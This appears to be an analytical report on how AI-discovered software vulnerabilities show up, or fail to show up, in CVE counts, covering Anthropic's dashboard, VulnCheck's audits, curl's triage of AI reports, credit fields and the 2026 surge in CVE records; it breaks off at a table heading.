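A chart of critical flaws that uses only NIST's scores could show a fall in 2024 just because the analysts had stopped scoring flaws, and another from mid-2025 as NIST left more of the scoring to others. Enriching old records later would raise the totals for past years, so the same search could return different results for 2024 depending on when it was run.

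Switching to CNA scores when NIST's are missing avoids some of these gaps but can create a false rise. Of the 40 kernel flaws, 21 count as high or critical with NIST's scores, while all 40 do with the kernel team's. If an AI system found 40 flaws like these in each of two years, and the chart switched from NIST's scores to the kernel team's in the second year, the yearly total of serious flaws would appear to rise by 90%.

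## How many real flaws are fixed without an identifier?

Nobody has a reliable overall figure, but probably more than half of the fixed flaws that AI found in open-source software have no CVE identifier. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched 629 flaws found by Anthropic's Claude models, and at least 399 of them (63%) had no CVE identifier, according to Anthropic's figures. Some will get one later, and many may have a GHSA identifier instead. The share also depends on what counts as a real flaw. In November, the curl project agreed that 41 of 45 AI-reported problems were real mistakes in its code, but it accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

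### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

Anthropic's dashboard is the fullest public record of what happens to an AI system's findings. The table compares its November totals with those from May. The May figures come from what Anthropic wrote at the time and from *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder.

| Total | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
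|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Identifiers | 88 patched flaws with a CVE identifier or GHSA | 230 CVE identifiers and 503 GHSAs, across all findings |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates and judged 94.2% of those valid. The rate could be quite different for the other 83%, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity. Applying 94.2% to every candidate would give an estimate of nearly 36,000 real flaws, most of which no outside firm has checked.

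Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the 6,009 valid findings to maintainers, or 31%. Many confirmed flaws were still waiting because Anthropic and its partners did not have enough people to report them. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the firms' independent review, and it warns that these may include false positives. Dividing all 5,087 reported findings by the 6,009 valid ones would therefore overstate the share at 85%.

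Maintainers had patched 12% of the findings reported to them. They had not necessarily rejected the other 88%, since they had acknowledged 3,635 reports and a patch can take months. The ratio of CVE identifiers to reports (230 to 5,087, or 4.5%) is low for the same reason, and it reflects how far the reports have progressed at least as much as their quality.

Comparing the 230 CVE identifiers with the 629 patched flaws is more useful. If each identifier covers only one finding, as was the case on Anthropic's public list, at most 230 of the patched flaws (37%) have an identifier and at least 399 do not. The number without one is higher than 399 if some of the 230 identifiers belong to flaws not yet patched, or if some findings have two identifiers, as four on the public list do.

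CVE identifiers and GHSAs together total 733, for 629 patched flaws. Many findings have both kinds of identifier, and some GHSAs cover the same findings as each other. For example, three GHSAs for FreeRDP each cover the same three findings. The totals therefore don't show how many patched flaws have neither a CVE identifier nor a GHSA.

### Why May and November don't form one series

In May, Anthropic wrote that maintainers had patched 97 flaws and that 88 "of those" had a CVE identifier or a GHSA. The 88 is a count of flaws rather than identifiers, so maintainers had fixed the other nine (9%) without either kind of identifier.

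The November total counts the identifiers for every flaw in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, patched or not. A patched flaw with both a CVE identifier and a GHSA added one to the May total but adds two to the November total. An unpatched flaw with an identifier added nothing to the May total but adds at least one to the November total.

A chart of 88 and 733 would therefore show an eightfold rise that is partly due to a change of definition. A chart of percentages would be more misleading, because the share of patched flaws with an identifier would seem to rise from 91% to 117%, or to fall from 91% to 37% if the November figure left out the GHSAs. To continue the May series, Anthropic would have to publish the number of patched flaws that have at least one identifier of either kind.

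The May figure may also have been unusually high, because maintainers probably patch the flaws they take most seriously first and may be more willing to publish advisories for those. The evidence for this is mixed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that by May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws Anthropic had reported, and that 65 had public advisories. If those 65 were all among the patched flaws, 87% of the patched high and critical flaws had advisories, slightly lower than the share for patched flaws of every severity.

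### Do VulnCheck's criticisms hold up?

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with the ledger in September and found that the totals did not match. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's separate list of CVE identifiers had 70 entries, while the ledger contained 82. For GHSAs, the corresponding figures were 49 and 77.

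Garrity also found 245 withdrawn entries, more than were marked as fixed, and 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He questioned whether Anthropic's true positive rate, then 91.4%, could be right given so many withdrawals.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and benefits if customers think a finder's own records are not enough. But his comparisons use figures that Anthropic published, so others can repeat them. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, June 2026) found that all 27 fixed flaws then in the ledger had CVE identifiers, but the ledger gave the identifier for only 14.

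Anthropic has since corrected some of the ledger's omissions. In June, Garrity complained that the ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, the only CVE identifier in Anthropic's first announcement of the project, and the identifier for a flaw in Ghost, a publishing program. Both identifiers are on the November list.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a withdrawn entry may be a finding that Anthropic retracted, one that repeats a known issue, or one whose details Anthropic edited, because an edit creates a new entry and cancels the old one. So the 245 withdrawals were not necessarily all mistakes. They also can't be compared directly with the true positive rate, which covers only findings that outside firms reviewed and counts duplicates as valid.

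By November the ledger had 419 withdrawals and about 1,650 duplicates, up from two duplicates in September. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and counts findings that match an already known issue as withdrawals. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) seems to misread the duplicates as confirmation of Garrity's warning that other people would find the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited.

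The duplicates explain a drop in Anthropic's count of unverified reports sent directly to maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic put this count at nearly 5,000 on 8 October. The November figure is 3,225, and the difference is close to the number of duplicates, 1,654. Removing the duplicates from the total of reported findings also raised the number of CVE identifiers per hundred reports, without any new identifiers. That number is 4.5, and it would have been 3.4 if the duplicates had stayed in the total.

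The total number of reports now matches the ledger almost exactly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Garrity counted 4,866 entries reported but not fixed and 217 fixed, for a total of 5,083, four fewer than on the dashboard.

But the dashboard and the ledger still give different numbers of patched flaws, 629 and 217, and the gap has widened. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details, which could explain part of the gap if the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic reveals it. However, maintainers had already patched 421 flaws by 8 September, 55 days before the November update, so at least 204 of the flaws missing from the ledger's count were patched more than 45 days before that update. Anthropic's notes on changes between updates don't mention the gap.

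The 18 early patches raise a different problem, which is who gets the credit. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only if the patch came after its report, so these 18 should not be among the 629, but they can still have identifiers. In June, Garrity gave the example of a flaw in Temporal, a system for running long computing jobs. The maintainers appeared to have patched it before Anthropic's report, and it is on the November list as CVE-2026-5199. Claude may have found the flaw independently, but it would have been fixed anyway.

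By 9 November, VulnCheck's Garrity had attributed 442 CVE identifiers to Anthropic, compared with 230 on Anthropic's dashboard a week earlier. His count draws on CVE records, GHSAs and Linux kernel commits as well as the ledger, so it may include flaws that Anthropic staff found outside this programme. It could also include identifiers that Anthropic has failed to match to its findings, as happened with 13 of the 27 flaws in June. Even if all 442 belonged to the 629 patched flaws, 187 of those flaws (30%) would have no CVE identifier.

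### Late or missing for good?

Some of these flaws will get CVE identifiers later. For example, on 6 May 2026 the curl project received the report of the flaw that Mythos found. Stenberg planned to publish the CVE record with the next release in late June, a normal delay of about seven weeks. That release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl update, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. A count in early June would have missed the ones that curl was holding for the release.

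Publication adds a further delay. Of the 230 CVE identifiers that Anthropic had counted by November, only 95 were on its public list.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will shorten its usual 90-day deadline for flaws it reports from January 2027, to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic will also publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The public list could then grow faster for a while, even if Claude finds no more flaws than before. But Anthropic has given maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws already past the 90-day deadline, which delays those entries.

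Delay could explain many of the 399 patched flaws without a CVE identifier, but probably not all of them. The number of patched flaws rose by 208 between September and November. Even if none of those 208 had an identifier yet, at least 191 flaws patched by early September would still have had none in November.

Eight weeks is a short time, though, and it has long been common for a fix to come before an identifier or public disclosure. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of security fixes that developers prepare in private, cites a calculation by Kroah-Hartman that Linux kernel bugs with CVE identifiers received those identifiers an average of 100 days after the fix. The calculation covers 2006 to 2018, before the kernel team assigned its own identifiers. The study also cites Li and Paxson, who matched 3,094 CVE records to changes in 682 open-source projects and found that developers had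 committed 70% of the security patches before public disclosure.

In extreme cases, the delay lasts years. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) examines CVE identifiers with unusually long delays. For 21 of them, the researchers could date the patch but not the original report, and disclosure came an average of 962 days after the patch. In another six cases, someone reported the flaw only after a patch was available, which the researchers regard as a sign of a silent fix.

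These delays are much longer than normal because the study chose slow cases. It also includes only flaws that eventually got an identifier, so it can't show how many never do. Its cases do mean that a flaw without an identifier after two years may still get one.

In February 2026, Anthropic described three vulnerabilities out of more than 500 that it said Claude had found. Malcolm looked for the fixes and found what appeared to be the right commit for each, but no CVE identifiers (*OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). Two of the fixes were not yet in a release. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers thought the flaws were less significant than Anthropic did, and whether the other 500 or so also lacked identifiers.

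Nine months later, Anthropic's public list includes one CVE identifier for OpenSC, which handles smart cards, but it may be for a different flaw. The list has none for cgif, a library for making animated images, or for Ghostscript, which processes printed documents. Somebody could have assigned these two flaws identifiers that Anthropic did not list, but it seems more likely now than in February that they will never get them.

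### Flaws that never reach an advisory

The simplest reason a flaw never gets an identifier is that the maintainer fixes it and does nothing more. Anthropic acknowledges that this happens, and it explains the nine flaws in May that had neither kind of identifier, unless those identifiers were merely late. Writing an advisory takes time that a volunteer may prefer to spend on the next fix. In its May update, Anthropic (2026) also identified the human capacity to assess, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck.

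Some flaws are in systems that only their owner runs. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical, according to The Indian Express. Cloudflare can presumably fix many of these on its own computers. A company that has already fixed a flaw for everyone has little reason to request an identifier, although Microsoft does assign identifiers to such flaws in its cloud services. The 2,000 bugs could therefore add almost nothing to a count of CVE identifiers.

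The same applies to some flaws that XBOW, a company with an AI system for security testing, reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people for reporting flaws. If XBOW finds a way to read other customers' data on a company's website, the company can fix the site and close the report, and outsiders may never learn about the flaw.

Developers may also fix a flaw before users receive the code. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects and can test code that is still in development. If it finds a new flaw and developers fix it before the next release, users have nothing to patch. Finding and fixing flaws this early can lower the later count of CVE identifiers. The Mythos report on curl found no flaws in the most heavily used parts of the code, and named OSS-Fuzz among the reasons not to expect any there.

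### How curl decides what is just a bug

A project may also fix a real mistake but decide that it is not a vulnerability. The Mythos report of May 2026 described five "confirmed security vulnerabilities" in curl, though only the AI had confirmed them. The curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already explained, and the team considered the remaining one "just a bug".

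The report also included problems that Mythos classified as ordinary bugs. It described about twenty bugs in all, with very few false alarms. Stenberg found the report useful and the bugs well explained, but only one of them was due to get a CVE record.

A larger test came in November through OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their maintainers' request. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes an email with 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which the AI rated one medium and 44 low. The curl team confirmed five, all as low, and judged that 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

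Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. People could cite the first figure to show that the AI was accurate or the second to show that it exaggerated. Anthropic's 94.2% rate on the dashboard measures something closer to the first, because the outside firms mainly check whether a bug is real and don't make the project's final decision.

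The decision also depends on when a project makes it. Stenberg says curl is gradually raising its requirements for classifying a problem as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have received CVE identifiers a year earlier. His team had already dealt with about 30 of the 41 problems when he wrote the post. At most five of those repairs can have an identifier, even though curl is a CNA and follows the CVE process carefully.

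Results from other AI tools at curl vary widely. AISLE claims 29 valid findings from before the project closed its paid bug bounty, consisting of 24 code changes and five security flaws with CVE identifiers. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison discusses a long list of possible problems that Joshua Rogers found with AI-assisted tools. By then, Stenberg had made 22 fixes and thought the list might contain one or two actual security flaws. Willison then found 49 completed changes that credited Rogers's data.

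| Source of the reports | Genuine problems | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | 29 | 5 | 17% |
| Rogers's AI-assisted tools | About 49 | Perhaps 1 or 2 | 2–4% |
| Mythos, May 2026 | About 20 | 1 | 5% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 41 | 5 | 12% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the tools. Rogers's list contained many minor code-quality problems, while AISLE's total includes only the findings it chose to submit. Mythos and OSS Scanner also searched code from which earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. But in all four groups, most of the genuine problems AI found in curl never became CVE records. The Linux kernel team, which treats doubtful bugs as vulnerabilities, would probably have assigned CVE identifiers to more of them.

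Maintainers elsewhere also tend to rate flaws as less severe than the AI does. In September, Garrity compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for the ledger findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers usually give their rating in a published advisory, so the comparison mostly leaves out flaws they thought too minor for one, and the disagreement over those could easily be greater.

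### What studies of silent fixes can measure

Developers can also fix a vulnerability without knowing that it is one. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) examined patches with no known effect on security and checked whether an attacker could have used the bugs they fixed to take full control of a computer. One bug had been public for more than ten months without a CVE identifier. It received CVE-2009-0024 after the researchers reported how serious it was.

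Suppliers used predictions about security to decide which fixes to distribute, so without an identifier, this patch spread less widely than others from the same period. Fedora 7, a version of Linux, never received it and remained vulnerable until its support ended in June 2008.

The method gives strong evidence for a single flaw, because the researchers worked out what an attacker could do with it. But each patch takes a lot of expert work, and one discovery isn't enough to estimate how often real flaws are fixed without an identifier. AI could greatly reduce that work. It could also lead to many new CVE identifiers for flaws that developers fixed long ago.

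Searching for security-related words in the descriptions of fixes is quicker but unreliable. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) tested such a search on 2,879 patches from OpenSSL, Linux and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The researchers counted a patch as a security fix if a public source, such as the NVD, already linked it to a vulnerability. The search missed 15% of the known security patches in Wireshark, 37% in Linux and almost 99% in OpenSSL.

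A researcher who relied on those words would therefore have concluded that OpenSSL hardly ever fixed vulnerabilities. The study also collected 166,250 unlabelled patches, assumed that some were silent security fixes, and tried to train software to recognise those fixes. The assumption is reasonable, but most of the patches are probably ordinary changes, so their number is not an estimate of flaws without an identifier.

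*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) explains why fixes without an identifier can stay hidden. Some maintainers don't realise that they have fixed a vulnerability, while others see a benefit in keeping quiet. MITRE and the NVD rely on people to submit flaws rather than searching for them.

*Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) starts with 250 GitHub security advisories that had no CVE identifier. The maintainers had already treated these flaws as security issues, so there was no need to guess which fixes were relevant to security. The researchers looked in each advisory for a reason the flaw might not need an identifier.

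The researchers found no valid reason for the missing identifier in 172 of the 250 advisories (68.8%). Some of these advised users to upgrade, some included a patch on the assumption that users would install it, and some concerned flaws that nobody had patched yet. None of these circumstances makes an identifier unnecessary under CVE rules. The researchers also examined 250 bug bounty reports without CVE identifiers and found that 175 (70%) contained no conversation between the reporter and the maintainers. They concluded that maintainers prioritize releasing the fix and neglect the CVE process.

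The 68.8% covers only advisories that lacked a CVE identifier, so the share of all vulnerabilities without one could be far lower. However, the study misses every flaw that a maintainer fixed without publishing an advisory. If the percentage also applied to the 503 GHSAs on Anthropic's dashboard, about two thirds of those without a matching CVE identifier should probably have had one. Anthropic has not published how many of the 503 lack a match.

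## Can CVE records show which flaws an AI found?

Some CVE records show that an AI helped find a flaw, but many would look the same whether or not an AI was involved. The main field for crediting a finder is optional, and CNAs left it empty in more than half of the published records in a sample from summer 2026. Searching the records for an AI company's name also turns up flaws in that company's own products, so someone has to read the results before counting them.

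### Where an AI could appear

The CVE Program's record format has a credits field for people, organisations and tools that helped find or handle a flaw. Each credit is free text with an optional type, such as "finder" for whoever identified the flaw or "analyst" for whoever checked that it is real. The "tool" type is for the names of tools used in discovery, so a CNA can already record an AI system there. But this type also covers fuzzers and other programs, and it doesn't show how much of the work the tool did.

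The description is less likely to name a finder. The suggested format is for CNAs to name the faulty component and product and explain what an attacker could do, so an AI company's name is most likely to appear there when the flaw is in something the company made. But some descriptions mention how a flaw was found, such as the one for the kernel flaw CVE-2025-38556, which names the fuzzer syzbot.

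The references are more useful because they often link to an advisory or a researcher's own account, which may explain how the finder used AI. But a search of the records doesn't cover the linked pages, so someone has to read them.

A CNA can also state how a flaw was discovered. In *Never Emitted*, a study of missing credits, Syed (2026) checked this entry in 303 records whose GitHub advisories publicly credited someone. It was "unknown" in 249, "external" in 28 and missing from 26. Even "external" shows only that the finder came from outside, not whether they used AI.

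### Who fills in the credits

The CNA fills in the credits. The record format limits their length but doesn't require evidence for them. Anyone can dispute a credit, just like any other part of a record. GitHub asks people to accept a credit before it appears on an advisory, but their acceptance doesn't confirm what tools they used.

Syed found credits in 46.9% of 4,889 published records. The 1,424 records from GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel team had none. Every record from the WordPress specialists Patchstack and Wordfence had credits, as did 57% of those from the Linux company Red Hat. Flaws found by an AI system are therefore much easier to identify from CVE records when they are in WordPress plugins than when they are in Windows.

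Syed gives the sample period as 1 June to 14 August, but also calls it two weeks in August. The shorter period is more plausible, because the sample has only 416 identifiers from the kernel team, which published 481 in the first 23 days of July alone. The overall percentage could be different in a different fortnight, if other CNAs published large batches then.

Syed checked 238 records that GitHub had assigned and found no credits in any of them, although every linked advisory named someone. VulnCheck filled in the credits in 92% of its records in Syed's sample. The FreeRDP flaw that Claude found has two identifiers, one from VulnCheck and one from GitHub. If both CNAs followed their usual practice, a search of the credits could find VulnCheck's record of the flaw but not GitHub's.

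Credits are also missing from the NVD's copies of the records, because its data format has no field for them. Syed checked the NVD's copies of 43 records that had credits, and none of the copies included them. Researchers have to search the original CVE records instead.

Kroah-Hartman replied to Syed that most CNAs don't fill in the field, partly because people squabble over who deserves the credit. "Most" may be an exaggeration, at least for larger CNAs, since only 16 of the 37 with at least 20 records in the sample never used the field. But the squabbling is a real difficulty, and Syed accepted it in reply as an argument against making credits mandatory.

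*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economic study of Project Glasswing, also found that fewer than half of CVE records named a finder. Adding suppliers' advisories and other sources raised the share of flaws with a known finder to 73%.

### The search for "Anthropic"

In a post of 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, VulnCheck reported that a search of all CVE records for the word "Anthropic" returned 75 records. Garrity, who ran the search, read each one and excluded 35 that described flaws in Anthropic's tools, such as its programming assistant Claude Code, or in other companies' software that connects to them. These records show that people found flaws in AI products, so they don't count as discoveries by AI.

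The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators. Of these, 28 were for Firefox, nine for wolfSSL and one each for FreeBSD, OpenSSL and the web server NGINX Plus. Claude was mentioned in 38 of the credits. The other two named only people and their employers, so a reader can't tell from them whether those people used an AI.

Nine of the 40 CVE records credit the security firm Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". VulnCheck's text gives ten, but its table credits one of the wolfSSL flaws to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic instead. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) describes a programme that pairs AI models with human experts, so these nine records are evidence of what models and experts can do together.

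Garrity could tie only one of the 40, CVE-2026-4747, to Project Glasswing. It is a flaw in FreeBSD that lets an attacker run code remotely. Its credit reads "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and doesn't mention Glasswing or Mythos. The link to Glasswing comes entirely from Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview found and exploited the flaw autonomously.

He left out the other 39 because nothing public linked them to the programme. CNAs had published 29 of them before the launch, but that doesn't prove an older model found them. CVE-2026-4747 itself came out on 26 March, and according to Mosk, the launch partners were already using Mythos that month. The credits name Claude without a version, so they don't show which model found the other flaws.

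Many of Mythos's finds were still secret, so the result was not an upper limit on what it had found. Anthropic had announced a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, without giving a CVE identifier for either. For other findings, it had published only hashes, digital fingerprints that let it prove later that it already knew the details. Six days after VulnCheck's post, Mozilla announced the 271 Firefox bugs it had found with Mythos, and its engineers must have known about many of them when Garrity ran his search.

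The search could also miss Mythos finds that were already public. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were both launch partners, but neither Microsoft nor the kernel team filled in any credits in Syed's sample. Even a partner that credits its own staff might not mention Anthropic.

Even a complete list would be a weak measure of the model's capability, because the number of finds also depends on what code people searched and for how long. VulnCheck concluded only that Glasswing's "publicly attributable impact" was limited so far, which was a fair reading of the records. Garrity soon added to the total a flaw in the encryption library Bouncy Castle that was published on the same day as his post.

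### Larger lists

By July, the largest of these counts was 1,061 flaws, from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity merged his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws that people found with AI's help. The report covers the first half of 2026 but doesn't specify whether all 1,061 records date from that period.

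Garrity had traced 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's findings. If those made up his whole list, at least 935 of the 1,061 came only from Berkeley, so the total would depend mostly on how Berkeley decides whether a flaw was found with AI. Credits can't be the only evidence, because the exploited flaws on the merged list include some in Windows and the Linux kernel, whose CNAs don't seem to use the field. Someone probably labelled these from advisories or researchers' accounts.

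*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026), published a day after Garrity's report, uses a much smaller set of flaws compiled by the security firm Securin. It calls them "publicly attributed" to AI but doesn't explain who made the attributions or how Securin checked them. It gives the set's size as both 185 and 186, and the share of memory errors as both 50.1% and 57.7%, so it may combine two versions of the data.

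Kjoelen (2026), in *The Mythos Hype Index*, used the narrowest rule, counting only CVEs that explicitly credit a large language model. Kjoelen, who is head of security at Barracuda, another security company, found fewer than 200 between the start of February and 12 May. He treats a low number as a sign that predictions about AI were exaggerated. If the predictions were correct, he would expect these CVEs to make up 12.8% of all CVEs.

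This biases the index against the predictions. Suppose AI had found exactly 12.8% of the flaws and every CNA that filled in the credits had named it. If credits were as common as in Syed's sample, only about 6% of records would credit an AI. Kjoelen acknowledges that many organisations may not disclose their use of AI, but his formula doesn't correct for that omission.

In *SoK*, a review of AI's ability to find and fix flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) accept either a credit or an entry on a list from an AI lab or supplier as evidence that AI found a flaw. This rule includes finds that a search of the credits would miss, but it relies more on companies' own claims. AISLE, for example, lists 231 CVE identifiers for flaws that it describes as "autonomously discovered". The credit for one of these flaws, in OpenSSL, names two AISLE employees and no AI, so a reader would have to know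 what AISLE does to infer that AI was involved.

| List | Basis for the label | CVE identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, April 2026 | Search for "Anthropic", then a person read each record | 40 |
| Kjoelen, May 2026 | Explicit credit to a large language model | Fewer than 200 |
| Garrity, July 2026 | Garrity's Anthropic list merged with Berkeley's | 1,061 |
| Verma, July 2026 | "Publicly attributed"; method not given | 185 or 186 |
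| AISLE | The finder's own claim | 231 |

Neither Garrity nor Verma reports how far the two July lists overlap. Even if all 185 of Verma's flaws were also on Garrity's list, the other 876 flaws on Garrity's would be missing from Verma's, so the lists share at most 17% of the flaws that appear on either of them. Garrity also doesn't report the overlap between the two lists he merged. A small overlap there would suggest that both of those lists were missing many AI finds.

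### Do attackers exploit AI-found flaws more often?

Garrity and Verma reached different conclusions about exploitation. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws he counted (1.3%), about the same as the 1.4% he reported for all vulnerabilities. Verma found that attackers had exploited four of 185 (2.2%), roughly four times the rate for all CVEs published in 2026.

The disagreement comes partly from Garrity's 1.4%. He divided the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, about 35,000. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation, according to the fuller edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Without those, the rate is at most 1%. The flaws on the AI list are presumably mostly recent, so the 1.3% seems somewhat above average too.

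That still isn't good evidence that attackers prefer flaws found by AI. The two results rest on 14 and 4 exploited flaws, so a few wrong labels could change them considerably. Researchers may also be more likely to publicise an AI's role when they have a working attack to show. A list based on public statements would then contain too many easily exploited flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) adds that the major AI programmes only started in April and May, and that evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure.

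### Missed finds and generous labels

Lists of AI-found flaws that rely on credits probably miss more flaws than they wrongly include. These lists miss a flaw if the CNA leaves the credits field empty, if the finder doesn't mention AI, or if the credit names only a person. Flaws a company finds internally are especially easy to miss, since a company such as Google may not publish which of its flaws AI found.

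Errors in the other direction are harder to measure because AI's contribution ranges from a small hint to the whole discovery. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human" (quoted by Garrity). Most people would probably call that an AI find. But a researcher who found a flaw by hand and used a model to tidy the report might also credit the model, and a simple list would label both flaws the same way.

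Sometimes several AI systems deserve credit for the same flaw. According to a timeline quoted by Willison, the security firm Wiz found a flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on, using its own tool Wiz Atlas with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, Google and OpenAI could each truthfully count that flaw in their own totals.

### Would a standard field help?

A standard field for the discovery method would solve some of these problems. If CNAs had to choose between "AI involved", "no AI involved" and "not known", researchers would no longer have to search for company names and filter out flaws in AI products. They could also count the records for which the method was not known. At present, an empty credits field could mean the supplier found the flaw itself, the finder declined credit, or the CNA didn't record the finder. Syed proposes an explicit marker for withheld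 credit, which would distinguish the second case from the others.

But CNAs can already name an AI as a tool, and a new field would help only if they filled it in. The many "unknown" entries in Syed's sample suggest that some CNAs would choose the easiest answer. Making the field mandatory would not prevent this, because CNAs would still need an "unknown" option.

CNAs would also have to trust the finder's account of how a flaw was found, since the report usually looks the same whatever the method. Some finders would have reasons to misstate the method. A company selling an AI system benefits from calling a find autonomous, and a freelance researcher may worry that maintainers will dismiss a report that mentions AI.

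A single answer about whether AI was involved would not show how much the AI contributed or which model version the finder used. It would also undercount the flaws in Mozilla's rollups, which group multiple bugs under one CVE. Mozilla could truthfully mark all three rollups in Firefox 150 as involving AI, but the records would then show three AI finds instead of 271.

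## Does the rise in published CVEs in 2026 measure what AI can find?

The rise in published CVEs only loosely measures what AI can find. CNAs published about 48,000 CVE records in 2025 and more than 100,000 between January and 21 November 2026, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. But the total also grew for other reasons, leaves out every flaw without an identifier, and depends on how quickly people can check, fix and assign identifiers to the flaws AI finds.

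### The totals

*Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, has the most useful series because it gives a total for every month since 2020. Epoch AI counts the records on the CVE Program's list by publication date. The monthly totals add up to 47,801 records for 2025 and 100,928 for 2026 up to 21 November.

Other totals differ by a few percent. Business Standard reported 45,207 flaws in the NVD from January to 27 July 2026, slightly more than Epoch AI's 44,661 for all seven months. The NVD also holds rejected records, which could explain the gap. By 25 October the NVD count had reached 88,770, according to *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a blog post by the security company DefectDojo. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported 100,222 from VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning.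 CVE.ICU's total for 2025 was 48,150.

On 4 December, Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) put the number of reported CVEs 114% above the total for all of 2025. That implies a 2026 count of 102,000 to 107,000, depending on whose 2025 total is used.

Google's figures show a slower rise than Epoch AI's. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group on 30 September, counts 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. Epoch AI's figures are 4,275 for January and 12,252 for August, so the monthly number almost tripled in its data but only doubled in Google's. The two may assign flaws to different months, for example if Google uses the date of first disclosure and Epoch AI uses the date of the CVE record.

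### FIRST's forecasts

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, forecasts how many CVEs will be published each year. Computer Weekly (2026) called its 2025 forecast "bang on", although the 49,972 CVEs that FIRST counted were at the upper end of the forecast range, not near the middle. FIRST then changed its method so that the range could extend further above the central forecast than below it.

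In February 2026, FIRST predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June, FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000. The number of CVEs that CNAs had published that year passed the new forecast in mid-September.

By 21 November, Epoch AI's total was 70% above the February forecast's median but still inside its interval. CNAs were publishing about 576 records a day that month. At that pace, the total would pass the interval's upper limit around 20 December and reach about 124,000 by the end of the year. Even a total inside the interval would be only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, because the upper limit is almost four times the lower one.

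The June forecast used more recent data but was still far too low. A similar model in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) shows how this can happen. Gamblin trained it on daily totals up to 30 April, and it forecast 65,632 records for the year, including 5,784 for October, when CNAs published 17,004. The model could only extend the growth in its training data, and most of the increase came after April.

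Gamblin also calculated that the first four months were 46% above FIRST's February forecast, but he used a forecast of 43,757 for the year, well below FIRST's published median of 59,427. The 20,293 records through April were 34% of that median, hardly more than expected for a third of the year.

### The case that AI is responsible

The timing is the best evidence. This table compares Epoch AI's totals for each pair of months.

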